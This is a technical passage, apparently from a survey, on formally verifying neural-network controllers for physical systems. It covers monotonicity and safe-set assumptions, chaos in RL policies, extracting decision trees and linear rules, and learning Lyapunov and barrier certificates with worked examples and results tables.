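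A monotonicity constraint in the wrong direction can rule out every safe controller. Suppose the action u in the plant x' = 1.1x + u never decreases as x increases. Two runs that start at 1 and −1 are 2 apart, and the gap grows by at least ten per cent a step because the action never reduces it. By the eighth step the runs are more than 4 apart, so at least one has left the safe range from −2 to 2. No such controller can make this plant safe, however large the network, but the decreasing controller u = −0.5x does.

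When the unsafe set is upper-closed, a controller can satisfy the same constraint and still be safe. If raising the input can only raise the next state, always applying the smallest input keeps every variable as low as possible. This constant controller is monotone, and it is safe whenever any controller is, although it may be useless for the task, like a car that never accelerates.

A monotone policy also does not guarantee a monotone loop. The controller u = −1.5x is monotone, but the resulting loop, x' = −0.4x, reverses the order of any two states, though it is still safe. A checker that relies on order has to bound the slope of the whole loop, including the plant.

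Alavi and colleagues point out that one can embed any system in a larger monotone one, so the assumption loses little generality. However, the embedding can reduce precision. One embedding of the small loop treats the upper and lower limits of x as separate variables, with 1.1 × upper − 0.5 × lower as the next upper limit. Starting from −1 and 1, this gives an upper limit of 1.6, which is as useless as the one from crude interval arithmetic. A better embedding gives the exact limit of 0.6, but finding it requires knowing that the loop as a whole is increasing.

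### The shape of the safe set

Whether the set of safe starting states is a box, or convex, or at least connected depends on the plant as much as on the network. Suppose a car approaching an obstacle can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second it needs 10 metres to stop, and at 20 it needs 40, so it can start safely from either of these combinations of speed and distance. Any box that contains both states also contains a speed of 20 at a distance of 10 metres, where no policy can prevent a collision. The true boundary is a curve, and a learner restricted to boxes has to leave out one of the two safe states.

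In the gearbox, boxes were justified because the speed only rises or only falls until the next shift. A neural network policy chooses a new action at every step, depending on the current state. The speed may rise from one state and fall from the next, or overshoot a target and return. A state between two safe ones may therefore be unsafe.

The order-preserving kind of monotonicity can also fail under a sensible policy. Suppose the car brakes fully once the obstacle is within 20 metres and otherwise coasts. Two such cars travel at 10 metres per second, one 21 metres from its obstacle and the other 19. The closer car is in the worse position, but it starts braking a tenth of a second earlier. After one second its speed is 5 metres per second, while the other car's is 5.5. It is still closer to its obstacle but is now slower than the other car, so the loop has not preserved the order. A proof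 that examines only the closest and fastest car in a region therefore no longer covers the others.

With a less sensible policy, the safe set can be extremely complicated. In the loop with the bump, x = 0.5 leads to the unsafe state 2.05, and 0.833 is also an unsafe starting state because it leads to 0.5. The next state rises from 0.27 to 2.05 as x goes from 0.45 to 0.5 on the rising side of the bump. Some state between 0.45 and 0.5 therefore leads to 0.5 and then to 2.05, another leads to that state, and so on without end. The unsafe starting states there form infinitely many separate intervals with safe states between them, even though the controller has only five neurons. A binary search that finds 0 and 1 safe would accept everything between them, including these unsafe states.

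A single counterexample can refute an assumption about shape. An unsafe state halfway between two safe ones disproves convexity, and an unsafe corner disproves a box. Proving the assumption is much harder because a state's safety depends on the whole future of the loop, which a one-step check of the network doesn't cover. It is usually better to leave the assumption unproved and check the finished candidate. In the loop with the bump, a sound closure check of the interval from 0 to 1 would immediately find the counterexample 0.5.

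### Sensitivity and chaos

Simulation and forward enclosures work best when nearby runs stay close together, which the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ measures. If two runs start a tiny distance apart, the distance after t steps is on average proportional to exp(λt). The runs converge if λ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. If they separate but stay within a bounded region, the loop is chaotic.

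Young and Pugeault estimated these exponents for seven simulated tasks, using policies trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. They trained three policies per algorithm and task, started from 20 initial states, and followed perturbations of 0.0001 for 1,000 steps. On the simple tasks, moving a point mass or balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents and Dreamer V3 slightly positive ones. On the walking and running robots, all three algorithms produced chaotic loops. Dreamer V3's exponent reached 0.161 on a two-legged walking task, although it earned 949 of 1,000 possible reward points. Without any control the exponents were zero, so the policies caused the chaos.

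In one of these loops, changing the angle of the robot's torso by 0.0005 degrees made the run visibly different after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably. Penalising divergence during training lowered Dreamer V3's exponents on six of the seven tasks, but the exponents were still positive on six of the seven.

Young and Pugeault (2026) try another remedy in *GIFT*. They take a trained policy, record 128 runs, select the one with the highest reward, and continue training with a new reward for staying close to that run and keeping pace with it. They attribute the chaos to ordinary rewards that leave much of the state unconstrained. The reward for humanoid walking, for instance, depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso. The table gives the exponents before and after the additional training for SAC and PPO, another common algorithm.

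| Task | SAC | SAC, retrained | PPO | PPO, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker, walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| Walker, run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
| Humanoid, stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
| Humanoid, walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
| Humanoid, run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

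Young and Pugeault describe the improvement as roughly tenfold for both algorithms, which is fair for SAC but not for PPO. SAC's reward on humanoid walking also rose, from 920 to 940. PPO's exponents fell by a factor of about three at most, and on one task the estimated exponent rose slightly. PPO's low exponents on the humanoid tasks also mean little, because its policies earned fewer than 100 of 1,000 points and had not learned the tasks.

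At an exponent of 0.1918, an error of 0.0001 grows to about 1 after 48 steps. At 0.0034, it grows only thirtyfold in 1,000 steps. A tool that follows the loop forward for 100 steps at the higher exponent would have to divide the initial set into about 200 million pieces along the most sensitive direction alone to keep the final enclosure as narrow as the initial set. At the lower exponent, it would need only two. A rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 1 after some 190 steps at the higher exponent, so a simulator that labels a particular starting state may by then no longer be following the run from that state.

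Chaos does not rule out a proof of safety by invariant, however. For the plant x' = 1.1x + u, take the controller

u = 0.9 − 2.9 ReLU(x) − 0.7 ReLU(−x)

The loop is then x' = 0.9 − 1.8|x|. Small differences grow by a factor of 1.8 at each step, which gives an exponent of 0.59, three times that of the humanoid. But if |x| is at most 1, the next state lies between −0.9 and 0.9, so |x| ≤ 1 is an inductive invariant and the loop is safe for all time. The controller u = −0.5x + 1 instead gives x' = 0.6x + 1, and all its runs converge to 2.5, which is unsafe. Sensitivity therefore determines which methods are practical, but it is little indication of whether the loop is safe.

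Convergence can also be proved. A loop is contracting if the distance between any two runs shrinks at a guaranteed exponential rate. This distance is measured by a contraction metric, which may vary from state to state. The condition depends on the loop's slopes, so a checker can divide the region into cells and use bounds to check the condition in each one. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, does this for loops where both the controller and the metric are neural networks, and uses the same check during training. He points out that the common alternative, penalising instability at sampled states, typically gives no guarantee away from the samples.

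*ContractionPPO* (2026) applies the idea to legged robots by training a PPO policy together with a metric and adding a loss for violations of the contraction condition. A low loss doesn't establish the guarantee, which requires the condition to hold at every state in the region. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) also learns the policy and the metric together. The learned policy needs only two passes through a network, whereas classical methods of this type must search for a shortest path between the current state and the reference while the system is running.

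### Testing an assumption or building it in

For properties of slopes, such as Lipschitz bounds, monotonicity and contraction, bound propagation now comes close to providing the general test that Seshia found missing in 2012. There is still no such test for the shape of the safe set.

The loop with the bump is increasing everywhere except on the falling side of the bump, from 0.5 to 0.55, which makes up 2.5 per cent of the range from −1 to 1. Measuring the slope at 100 random states has an 8 per cent chance of missing this part. If a similar defect in a six-variable system occupied 2.5 per cent of each variable's range, it would take about four billion random states on average to hit it once.

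A gradient-based search for violations is often far more efficient than random sampling, but here the slope is constant outside the bump, so a search that starts there has no gradient to guide it. Bound propagation cannot prove this network safe, because the bounds for any cell that contains the falling side must allow a negative slope. As always with such bounds, the proof may also fail for a network without any defect.

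Building the property into the architecture removes the need to test for it, and the property survives retraining. The restricted class might not contain a good controller, however, so the question of validity remains. Theory can sometimes answer it. *React to Surprises* (2025) describes a class of recurrent policies that keep the closed loop stable whatever their parameters are, so training can search freely within it. The paper proves that, for certain nonlinear systems, this class covers every contracting and Lipschitz closed loop.

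The same paper considers nonlinear plants, policies that observe only part of the state, and the requirement that nearby runs converge. When all three are combined, outside disturbances can leave only a weaker form of convergence. Such guarantees also depend on a correct model of the plant, which no choice of architecture can ensure.

| Assumption | Status for neural network policies | Test | Cost if it is false |
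|---|---|---|---|
| The network is piecewise linear | True by construction with ReLUs, false with tanh or SiLU; the loop also needs a piecewise-linear plant | Read the architecture and the plant model | Exact methods do not apply; an approximation without an error bound can certify an unsafe loop |
| The Lipschitz constant is at most L | True by construction if L comes from the weights, but often loose; only observed if L comes from samples | Multiply the layers' constants, or bound the slopes cell by cell | If L is too large, the grid becomes unaffordable; if it is too small, the certificate can be false |
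| The policy is monotone | True by construction with constrained weights, otherwise sometimes provable | Bound the sign of the gradient, or search for violations with a solver | A constraint in the wrong direction can exclude every safe controller |
| The closed loop is monotone | Sometimes provable; depends on the plant as well | Bound the slopes of the whole loop | A check of corners alone can miss unsafe states |
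| The safe set is a box, convex or connected | Usually only observed; depends on the plant as well | Look for unsafe states between safe ones, and check the finished candidate | With a sound final check, a lost proof; without one, unsafe states in the result |
| Nearby runs stay close together | True by construction for some architectures, sometimes provable, often false for walking robots | Bound the contraction condition cell by cell; measured exponents are only an indication | Forward enclosures become too wide and long simulations unreliable, but an invariant may still exist |

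## Extracting a simpler controller that can be proved safe

The shape a network learns in training can make a checker fail, as the narrow bump did in the earlier example. Another approach leaves the network unchanged and proves a simpler controller safe. The network serves as an oracle that gives an action for any state the learner chooses. The learner uses these actions to fit a surrogate, a controller of a restricted form such as a decision tree or a linear rule. A checker then tries to prove that the surrogate keeps the closed loop safe.

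The structure hypothesis is that some controller of the restricted form is safe. This is weaker than assuming that the network itself is simple, and it can hold even if the network is unsafe. The network with the bump, for example, is unsafe, but from its outputs at −1, 0 and 1, a learner limited to rules of the form u = −kx finds k = 0.5, which gives the safe loop x' = 0.6x.

As with the finite controllers extracted from recurrent networks, the proof covers only the surrogate. If engineers still use the original network to control the system, they need a further safeguard, such as a shield that is built from the surrogate and overrides the network's unsafe actions at run time.

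### Why plain imitation fails

The simplest learner records runs of the network and fits a tree to the recorded actions. But a single wrong action by the tree can take the machine into states that the network never visited, where the learner has no examples. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites a worst-case bound on how much worse the tree can perform. If the tree picks a wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the network visits, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, the tree's total penalty over T steps can exceed the network's by up to T²ε. With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the tree makes about one mistake every five runs, but each mistake can affect up to 200 steps, so the bound is 40 per run.

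The DAGGER algorithm collects the missing examples by letting the tree control the system and recording the action the network would have taken in each state. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, which builds on DAGGER and also accounts for how serious each mistake is.

They illustrate the need for this with a small example that amounts to a corridor. A run starts in the middle, a door near the left end is worth 30 points, and the right end is worth 29.5. The oracle walks left and takes the door. A student that always walks left agrees with the oracle everywhere except at the door, which it walks past, so it scores 0. A student that always walks right scores 29.5, although it disagrees with the oracle at almost every step. A learner that counts mistakes would choose the first student because it disagrees with the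 oracle less often.

VIPER weights the examples with the oracle's Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward for taking action a in state s and following the oracle afterwards, and V(s) is the total reward for following the oracle throughout. The weight of a state is

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

which is the most that a single wrong action there can cost. If a wrong push on an upright pole reduces the expected reward from 200 to 199, the weight is 1. If the same push on a falling pole reduces it from 150 to 5, the weight is 145. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

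1. Run the current controller (the network in the first round, the latest tree after that) and record the network's action in every state visited.
2. Add these examples to all earlier ones.
3. Draw a training set in which each example appears with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a new tree to this set with a standard tree-learning algorithm.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

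For learners with a convex loss function, Bastani and colleagues prove that the excess cost grows in proportion to T instead of T² if the learner does well on the heavily weighted states. The loss of a decision tree is not convex, so VIPER itself lacks this guarantee. The tree may be worse or larger as a result, but a later proof about it would still be sound. Li, Yu and colleagues also object that VIPER doesn't distinguish a slightly wrong action from a disastrous one, and that the tree has to fit states the network might never encounter. Their method scores every action separately and can work from the network's own runs.

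### What VIPER's trees could prove

| Task | Tree size | Property | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | The action stays the same within some distance of a given state | Under 3 s per state | Distances of 0.5 to 2.8 at five states |
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes | The ball never gets past the paddle | Under 5 s | Counterexample; proved after either of two repairs |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s | Proved for a linear model |
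| Cart-pole, balancing | 3 nodes, with linear rules at the leaves | Runs from a small region converge to the target | 3.9 s | Proved for a polynomial model |

Bastani and colleagues had no model of the Atari game, so they could only check the tree by itself, not whether the controller wins. A controller that always moves the paddle up would pass this check. The result does show that a tree is much easier to analyse than a neural network. On a network for the same game, the solver Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The weighting also made the tree smaller. Without it, DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same perfect score.

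In toy Pong, a wall replaces the opponent. The ball's motion and the tree are both piecewise linear, so the SMT solver Z3 can analyse them together. The proof shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies each time the ball returns, so the guarantee holds for unlimited time.

The network scored perfectly in 50 test games, and the tree also played perfectly. Z3 nevertheless found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree can make the paddle swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues made two fixes by hand, either of which was enough for a proof. One adds a node to the tree that chooses a safer action in the affected region. The other lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9, which changes the plant, not the controller. The original network did not fail on this counterexample, so the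 extraction introduced the error, but nobody knows whether the network fails elsewhere.

On the moving cart-pole, a controller that uses one test to choose between two forces earns the full reward over 200 steps. The proof covers ten steps, or 0.2 seconds at the competition benchmark's step length of 0.02 seconds.

For the balancing task, neither the network nor the extracted tree made the pole converge to the upright position, because the reward only required it not to fall. A faithful surrogate of the network would have had the same shortcoming, so Bastani and colleagues had to replace the network as the oracle with a classical optimal controller computed from the system model.

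### A linear rule and its certificate

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) restricts the surrogate further and searches for its proof at the same time. The user supplies a sketch, a program with unknown numbers. For an inverted pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the sketch is a = θ₁η + θ₂ω, where a is the control action.

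The search starts with both numbers at zero. In each round it tries a small shift in a random direction and another in the opposite direction, simulates the rule with each, and moves the numbers towards the version that scores better. The score rises as the rule's actions get closer to the network's and falls sharply with each unsafe state in the simulation.

Runs of the pendulum start with η and ω within 20 degrees and 20 degrees per second of zero, and states with either value beyond 90 are unsafe. The search returned

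a = −12.05η − 5.87ω

A sum-of-squares solver then searched for a barrier certificate among polynomials of a limited degree. A degree-four polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients. The solver found a certificate, which proves the rule safe for unlimited time on a polynomial model that advances in fixed steps.

For a pendulum with a mass of one kilogram and a length of one metre, the proof is short enough to do by hand. Near the upright position gravity contributes an acceleration of about 9.8η, so a step of 0.01 seconds gives

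η' = η + 0.01ω

ω' = ω + 0.01(9.8η − 12.05η − 5.87ω) = ω − 0.01(2.25η + 5.87ω)

The function E = 14η² + 2ηω + ω² − 6,800 is a barrier certificate for this loop:

- On the initial set, E is largest where η and ω are both 20 or both −20, and there it equals 0.
- E is at most 0 only if |η| is below 22.9 and |ω| is below 85.6, so it is positive at every unsafe state.
- One step changes E by about −0.0445(η − 1.35ω)² − 0.013ω², which is never positive.

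The exact pull of gravity depends on the sine of the angle. Within this set, the exact pull is less than three per cent weaker than the approximation, and the set remains closed when the exact pull is used.

When the solver finds no certificate, it often provides no failing run either. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a different kind of counterexample, an initial state that no proof covers yet. Their tool picks such a state and looks for a rule and a certificate that work for all initial states. After each failure, it halves the region around the chosen state and tries again. Each success yields a rule and an invariant in which that rule is safe. The loop ends when Z3 confirms that the invariants together contain every initial state, which may never happen.

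The resulting program applies the first rule inside the first invariant, the second rule in the part of the second invariant outside the first, and so on. Each rule keeps the state inside its own invariant, so no run can leave their union.

Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this on the Duffing oscillator, a damped spring that stiffens as it stretches. With position x and velocity y, the first rule was 0.39x − 1.41y. Its invariant left out the initial state x = 2.249, y = 2, so the tool added a second rule, 0.88x − 2.34y, which covered the remaining initial states.

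### Is one linear rule enough?

Zhu and colleagues hypothesize that a linear rule can be enough for safety even where it is not enough for good performance. They cite earlier experiments in which a robot under linear control learned to stand up but not to walk efficiently. The table gives their results for fifteen systems. The last two columns show the average number of steps each system takes to settle, first under the network with a shield and then under the extracted program alone.

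| System | State variables | Synthesis time | Linear rules | Network with shield | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 2 | 160 s | 1 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| DC motor | 3 | 68 s | 1 | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Tape drive | 3 | 42 s | 1 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Magnetic pointer | 3 | 85 s | 1 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Suspension | 4 | 41 s | 1 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Blood glucose | 3 | 168 s | 1 | 2,464 | 2,599 |
| Data centre cooling | 3 | 168 s | 1 | 14.6 | 40.1 |
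| Quadcopter | 2 | 67 s | 2 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum, 23-degree limit | 2 | 1,107 s | 3 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 998 s | 4 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 185 s | 1 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 183 s | 1 | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 609 s | 4 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1,217 s | 1 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 618 s | 1 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

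A single linear rule was enough for eleven of the fifteen systems, including the two largest. Some of these are weak tests, because linear control is the textbook method for the first five systems, which are linear, and the networks for the first seven never failed in simulation. The self-driving car, lane keeping, the eight-car platoon and the filtered oscillator are better evidence, because the network had unsafe runs on all four and a single rule was proved safe for each. The program alone performed worse, taking longer to settle on every system, from 2.5 per cent longer for the DC motor to 3.5 times as long for the self-driving car.

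The other four systems needed two to four rules. For the pendulum with the 23-degree limit, the hand calculation suggests that one safe linear rule exists, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that finding one is difficult, "if not impossible". The calculation's invariant keeps the angle below 22.9 degrees, so the original rule already meets the stricter limit for the one-metre pendulum. With another mass or length, other coefficients produce the same small-angle loop if the motor is strong enough.

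The Duffing oscillator also needs only one rule instead of two. It starts with |x| at most 2.5 and |y| at most 2, it is unsafe if either exceeds 5, and y changes at the rate −0.6y − x − x³ + a. Under the rule a = −4y, applied in continuous time, the energy y²/2 + x²/2 + x⁴/4 never rises, which keeps |x| below 2.61. The spring therefore contributes less than 20.4 to the rate of change of y. At |y| = 5, the damping and the control together push y back toward zero at a rate of 4.6 × 5 = 23, so |y| cannot grow past 5.

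The number of rules is thus an upper limit that depends on the search and on the certificates it can find. This would also explain why the four-car platoon needed four rules and the eight-car platoon only one. In further tests, the degree of the certificate greatly affected the solving time. On the pendulum benchmark, the solver found no quadratic certificate within two hours but found one of degree four in 23 seconds. For the eight-car platoon, it took nine minutes with degree four and more than two hours with degree eight.

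The network was still useful as a guide. When Zhu and colleagues limited the pendulum's control action to between −1 and 1, they failed to train a suitable linear rule directly, by reinforcement learning or by random search, but they quickly found one by imitating the network.

### Richer forms of surrogate

A standard decision tree tests one variable at a time, so it can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a mixture of expert trees, in which linear functions of the state determine which of several small trees chooses the action. In a grid where the correct action depends on which side of the diagonal the agent is on, VIPER's trees grew from 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid to 21 on a 10 × 10 grid, while the mixture needed 3 nodes for every size.

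For the cart-pole, one of the best mixtures reduces to a single linear test. With cart position x, cart velocity v, pole angle θ and angular velocity ω, it pushes right if

2.18x + 7.22v + 20.64θ + 25.33ω > −1

and left otherwise. The best mixtures agreed with the network in over 99 per cent of states, compared with 97 per cent for the best VIPER tree, though all of them earned the full reward. Vasic and colleagues verified the same ten-step property on a linear model as Bastani and colleagues. This took 6 to 12 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight, so the added flexibility made the proofs slower.

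Other methods extract short programs, and *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes two of them. NDPS searches for a program whose outputs match the network's on recorded states. This works poorly if no program in the language can express what the network does, a problem known as the representation gap. PROPEL therefore trains the network to stay close to what the programs can express.

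According to *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025), a small tree that imitates a complex policy can perform poorly because imitation uses its few nodes ineffectively. A method that optimises the tree directly for the task clearly outperformed VIPER at small sizes. *In Search of Trees* (2024) uses no network. It searches for the best small tree by running candidates on a deterministic simulator, and it guarantees that the result is optimal for a fixed grid of possible tests and a finite set of starting states. The guarantee covers only performance from those states, so proving safety from all initial states would still require a checker.

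### Faithfulness and proof on harder tasks

For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that earned 4,014 points, compared with 4,189 for the network. The tree had 9,757 nodes, and they did not verify any of its properties.

Close agreement on recorded states can also be misleading. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree closely matched the network's continuous forces on the same states. But when the tree controlled the system itself, it switched rapidly between opposite forces, which the network did not do.

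*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) extracts decision trees from networks that coordinate five to seven simulated drones. Trees trained on raw observations chose the network's action 78.2 per cent of the time. With hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, this rose to 97.9 per cent. At that rate, a tree would still differ from the network about four times per drone in a 200-step run. The trees are also fairly large, with about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20.

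A probabilistic model checker found that the trees met 16 of 18 properties, including a collision probability of 0.3 per cent against a limit of 1 per cent. These results are estimates even for the trees, because the analysis considers two drones at a time and represents the others by behaviour estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal add the collision probabilities of all 21 pairs and get 0.41 per cent. They put the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 in total. Adding this error would raise the sum to 2.09 per cent, about twice the limit, although they claim it would still be well below the limit. Their simulations gave 0.38 per cent, so the estimate of 0.41 per cent may well be accurate, but the evidence for it is statistical.

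*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts the network into an exactly equivalent decision tree, so a proof about the tree also holds for the network. The tree can be large, however. The 20-neuron network that folds an interval ten times has 1,024 linear pieces, so an equivalent tree needs at least 1,024 leaves.

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) returned to the cart-pole with trees trained directly by reinforcement learning. Their checker follows sets of states forward, splits them exactly at the tree's thresholds, and encloses the plant's motion with interval arithmetic. It could not verify 200 steps for any tree with a near-maximal reward, and for one of these trees it verified only 27. Some of these trees may be safe, since the enclosures can cause false alarms.

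König and colleagues then use the failures for training. They trace each violating set back ten steps, to a point where the controller may still recover, and start half the new training runs from there. This raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Two rounds with these counterexamples achieved as much as ten rounds of the same training without them. On a second task, in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill, 53 of 60 attempts produced a tree that provably drives the car to the top within 200 steps from every starting position.

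Zhu and colleagues had already proved their version of the cart-pole safe for unlimited time, using four linear rules. The form of the controller probably explains part of the difference. A tree that can only push left or right at full strength keeps disturbing the pole even when it is upright, whereas a linear rule pushes less as the pole approaches its target. A tree may need only three nodes to earn the full reward, but an invariant is easier to find for the linear rule because it lets the system settle.

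## Learning a certificate for the network itself

A linear rule usually performs worse than the network it replaces, as it did on all fifteen systems that Zhu and colleagues tested. The alternative is to keep a neural network as the controller and learn a safety certificate for it. The structure hypothesis then restricts the certificate, for example to a quadratic function, a polynomial of higher degree or a second, smaller network. As in any search for an invariant, a false hypothesis can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one, provided that a sound checker tests the result.

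Many of these methods also train the controller, because a network trained only for reward may have no simple certificate. They train the controller and the certificate together until the pair passes the check. The proof then applies directly to a neural controller, but its weights differ from those of any network the engineer started with.

### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

Much of this work proves convergence to a target state and obtains safety along the way. With the target at 0, a Lyapunov function V for a discrete-time loop g must satisfy two conditions:

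- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.

V then shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step. For the loop x' = 0.6x, V(x) = x² meets both conditions with κ = 0.64. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to the target. If the conditions hold throughout the level set of states with V(x) < ρ, that set lies inside the region of attraction. If it also contains every initial state and no unsafe one, it is an inductive invariant.

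A checker can usually examine only a bounded box of states. Even if V falls everywhere in the box, some runs that start there may not converge, because they can leave the box. Take the loop x' = 2y, y' = 0.2x, with V = x² + 9y² and the box where x and y both lie between −1 and 1. One step changes V to 0.36x² + 4y², which is at most 4/9 of its old value. But the step from (0, 1), which lowers V from 9 to 4, leads to (2, 0), outside the box. The check did not cover that state, and a network may behave quite differently there.

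The level set V < 1 avoids the problem because it lies entirely inside the box. A run could leave the set only if V increased, which the check rules out. The set's area is 1.05, about a quarter of the box's.

Li and colleagues use a condition that can certify a larger region. It requires that at every state in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is also in the box. In the example, the condition holds for ρ = 2.25. That level set extends outside the box, but each of its states has |y| < 0.5, so the next state has |x| < 1. The part of the level set inside the box is therefore invariant, and its area is 1.84, about three quarters more than before.

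The same method can account for disturbances such as wind. Suppose a disturbance can add at most v to V in one step. From any state with V ≤ ρ, the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + v, which does not exceed ρ if v ≤ κρ. A larger decrease per step therefore allows larger disturbances. For the loop x' = 0.6x + w with V = |x|, κ is 0.4, so a state that starts in the set |x| ≤ 1 stays there under every disturbance w of size up to 0.4.

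### Checking a learned barrier certificate

A barrier certificate does not require convergence, so it also suits tasks such as driving around a track, where the car never settles at one point. Only the closure condition, that no step leads from B ≤ 0 to B > 0, involves the controller. If B is a network, the checker evaluates it at both x and g(x), so the expression it checks contains two copies of B as well as the controller and the plant.

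In continuous time, Li and colleagues describe the safe set by a function h that is at least 0 inside it. They require the rate of change of h along the motion to be at least −αh, for some positive α, wherever h ≥ 0. Deep inside the set, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the boundary. A run that starts with h = 1 has h ≥ exp(−αt) after t seconds, so it never leaves the safe set.

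A control barrier function requires only that some permitted action satisfy this inequality at each state. If the action enters the plant's equations linearly and the permitted actions form a polytope, the best action is always at a corner. For a drone with separate limits on four rotors, the checker compares 16 corners at each state.

The controller must still choose a suitable action, and Abate contrasts two ways of doing this. Many methods first find such a function, then solve an optimisation problem for each action at run time. Edwards and co-authors instead learn a feedback controller together with a certificate for the resulting closed loop, so the proof covers the controller's own choices. The fast checks by Vertovec and colleagues are for control barrier functions, so they do not cover these choices.

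### From sampled states to a formal proof

Abate calls the combination of a proof rule and a neural certificate a "neural proof". The rule is a list of inequalities that imply the desired property, and the certificate is a function that satisfies them. Changing the rule changes the property being proved, so proving that a program terminates, for example, requires a function that falls at every step and reaches its minimum where the program stops. In 2021, Abate and co-authors released Fossil, a tool that trains certificates and checks them with an SMT solver. Its 2024 successor, Fossil 2.0, can also learn controllers.

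Two groups describe the loop in detail for learned controllers: Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, and Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*. Both follow the CEGIS pattern:

1. **Sample.** The program draws states from the region of interest. Hu and colleagues start with 15,000.
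2. **Prepare the networks.** Joint training from random weights often fails, because a random controller tends to make the loop unstable. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the controller to imitate a classical linear one, then train the certificate alone. Hu and colleagues first fit the certificate to a simple quadratic.
3. **Train.** The loss penalises violations of the conditions at the sampled states. For the decrease condition, Ledesma Martin and Pauli average ReLU(V(g(x)) − V(x) + δ), which is zero only if V falls by at least the margin δ at every sample.
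4. **Search cheaply.** From many random states, a gradient search moves towards larger violations and returns to the region whenever it steps outside.
5. **Verify.** A sound checker examines the whole region, apart from any neighbourhood of the target that the method treats separately. Any counterexamples go back into training.

The gradient search can miss violations because tanh is almost flat for large inputs, which leaves little gradient to follow. Hu and colleagues therefore offer a particle swarm as an alternative, which needs no gradients and moves its search points, with some randomness, towards the worst violations found so far. They also describe a network trained to generate violating states directly.

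Abate mentions a variant by Rickard and co-authors that drops the SMT solver and derives a statistical guarantee from the training samples. This avoids the most computationally demanding step and does not need a model of the plant, but a small probability of error remains.

### Training on the verifier's bounds

Li and colleagues object that counterexample-guided training typically needs specially designed initial weights and may produce a model that is hard to verify. This is because the training signal disappears once the search finds no violations, even if the condition holds by only a very small margin.

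The small plant x' = 1.1x + u shows the effect. Suppose the controller u = −a ReLU(x) + a ReLU(−x) must keep every state that starts in the set |x| ≤ 1 inside it. With a = 0.11, the largest next state is 0.99, so no counterexample exists. But plain interval arithmetic needs 11 cells to prove this for x between 0 and 1, compared with two when a = 0.2. If the same difference arose in each of six variables, the first controller would need about 28,000 times as many cells as the second.

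Training on the bounds themselves solves this problem. Bound propagation is ordinary arithmetic on the network's weights, so a program can compute how each bound changes with each weight. With two cells and a = 0.11, the upper bound for x between 0.5 and 1 is 1.1 − 0.5a = 1.045, which exceeds the limit by 0.045. Raising a lowers this bound, so gradient descent increases a until it reaches 0.2, where the bound equals 1 and the two-cell proof succeeds.

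Li and colleagues apply this to boxes that together cover the region. For a condition of the form F(x) > 0, the verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on F in each box, and the loss is the average of ReLU(−bound). If training cannot raise the bound in some box above zero, the program splits that box and continues. It can also add the usual loss on counterexamples.

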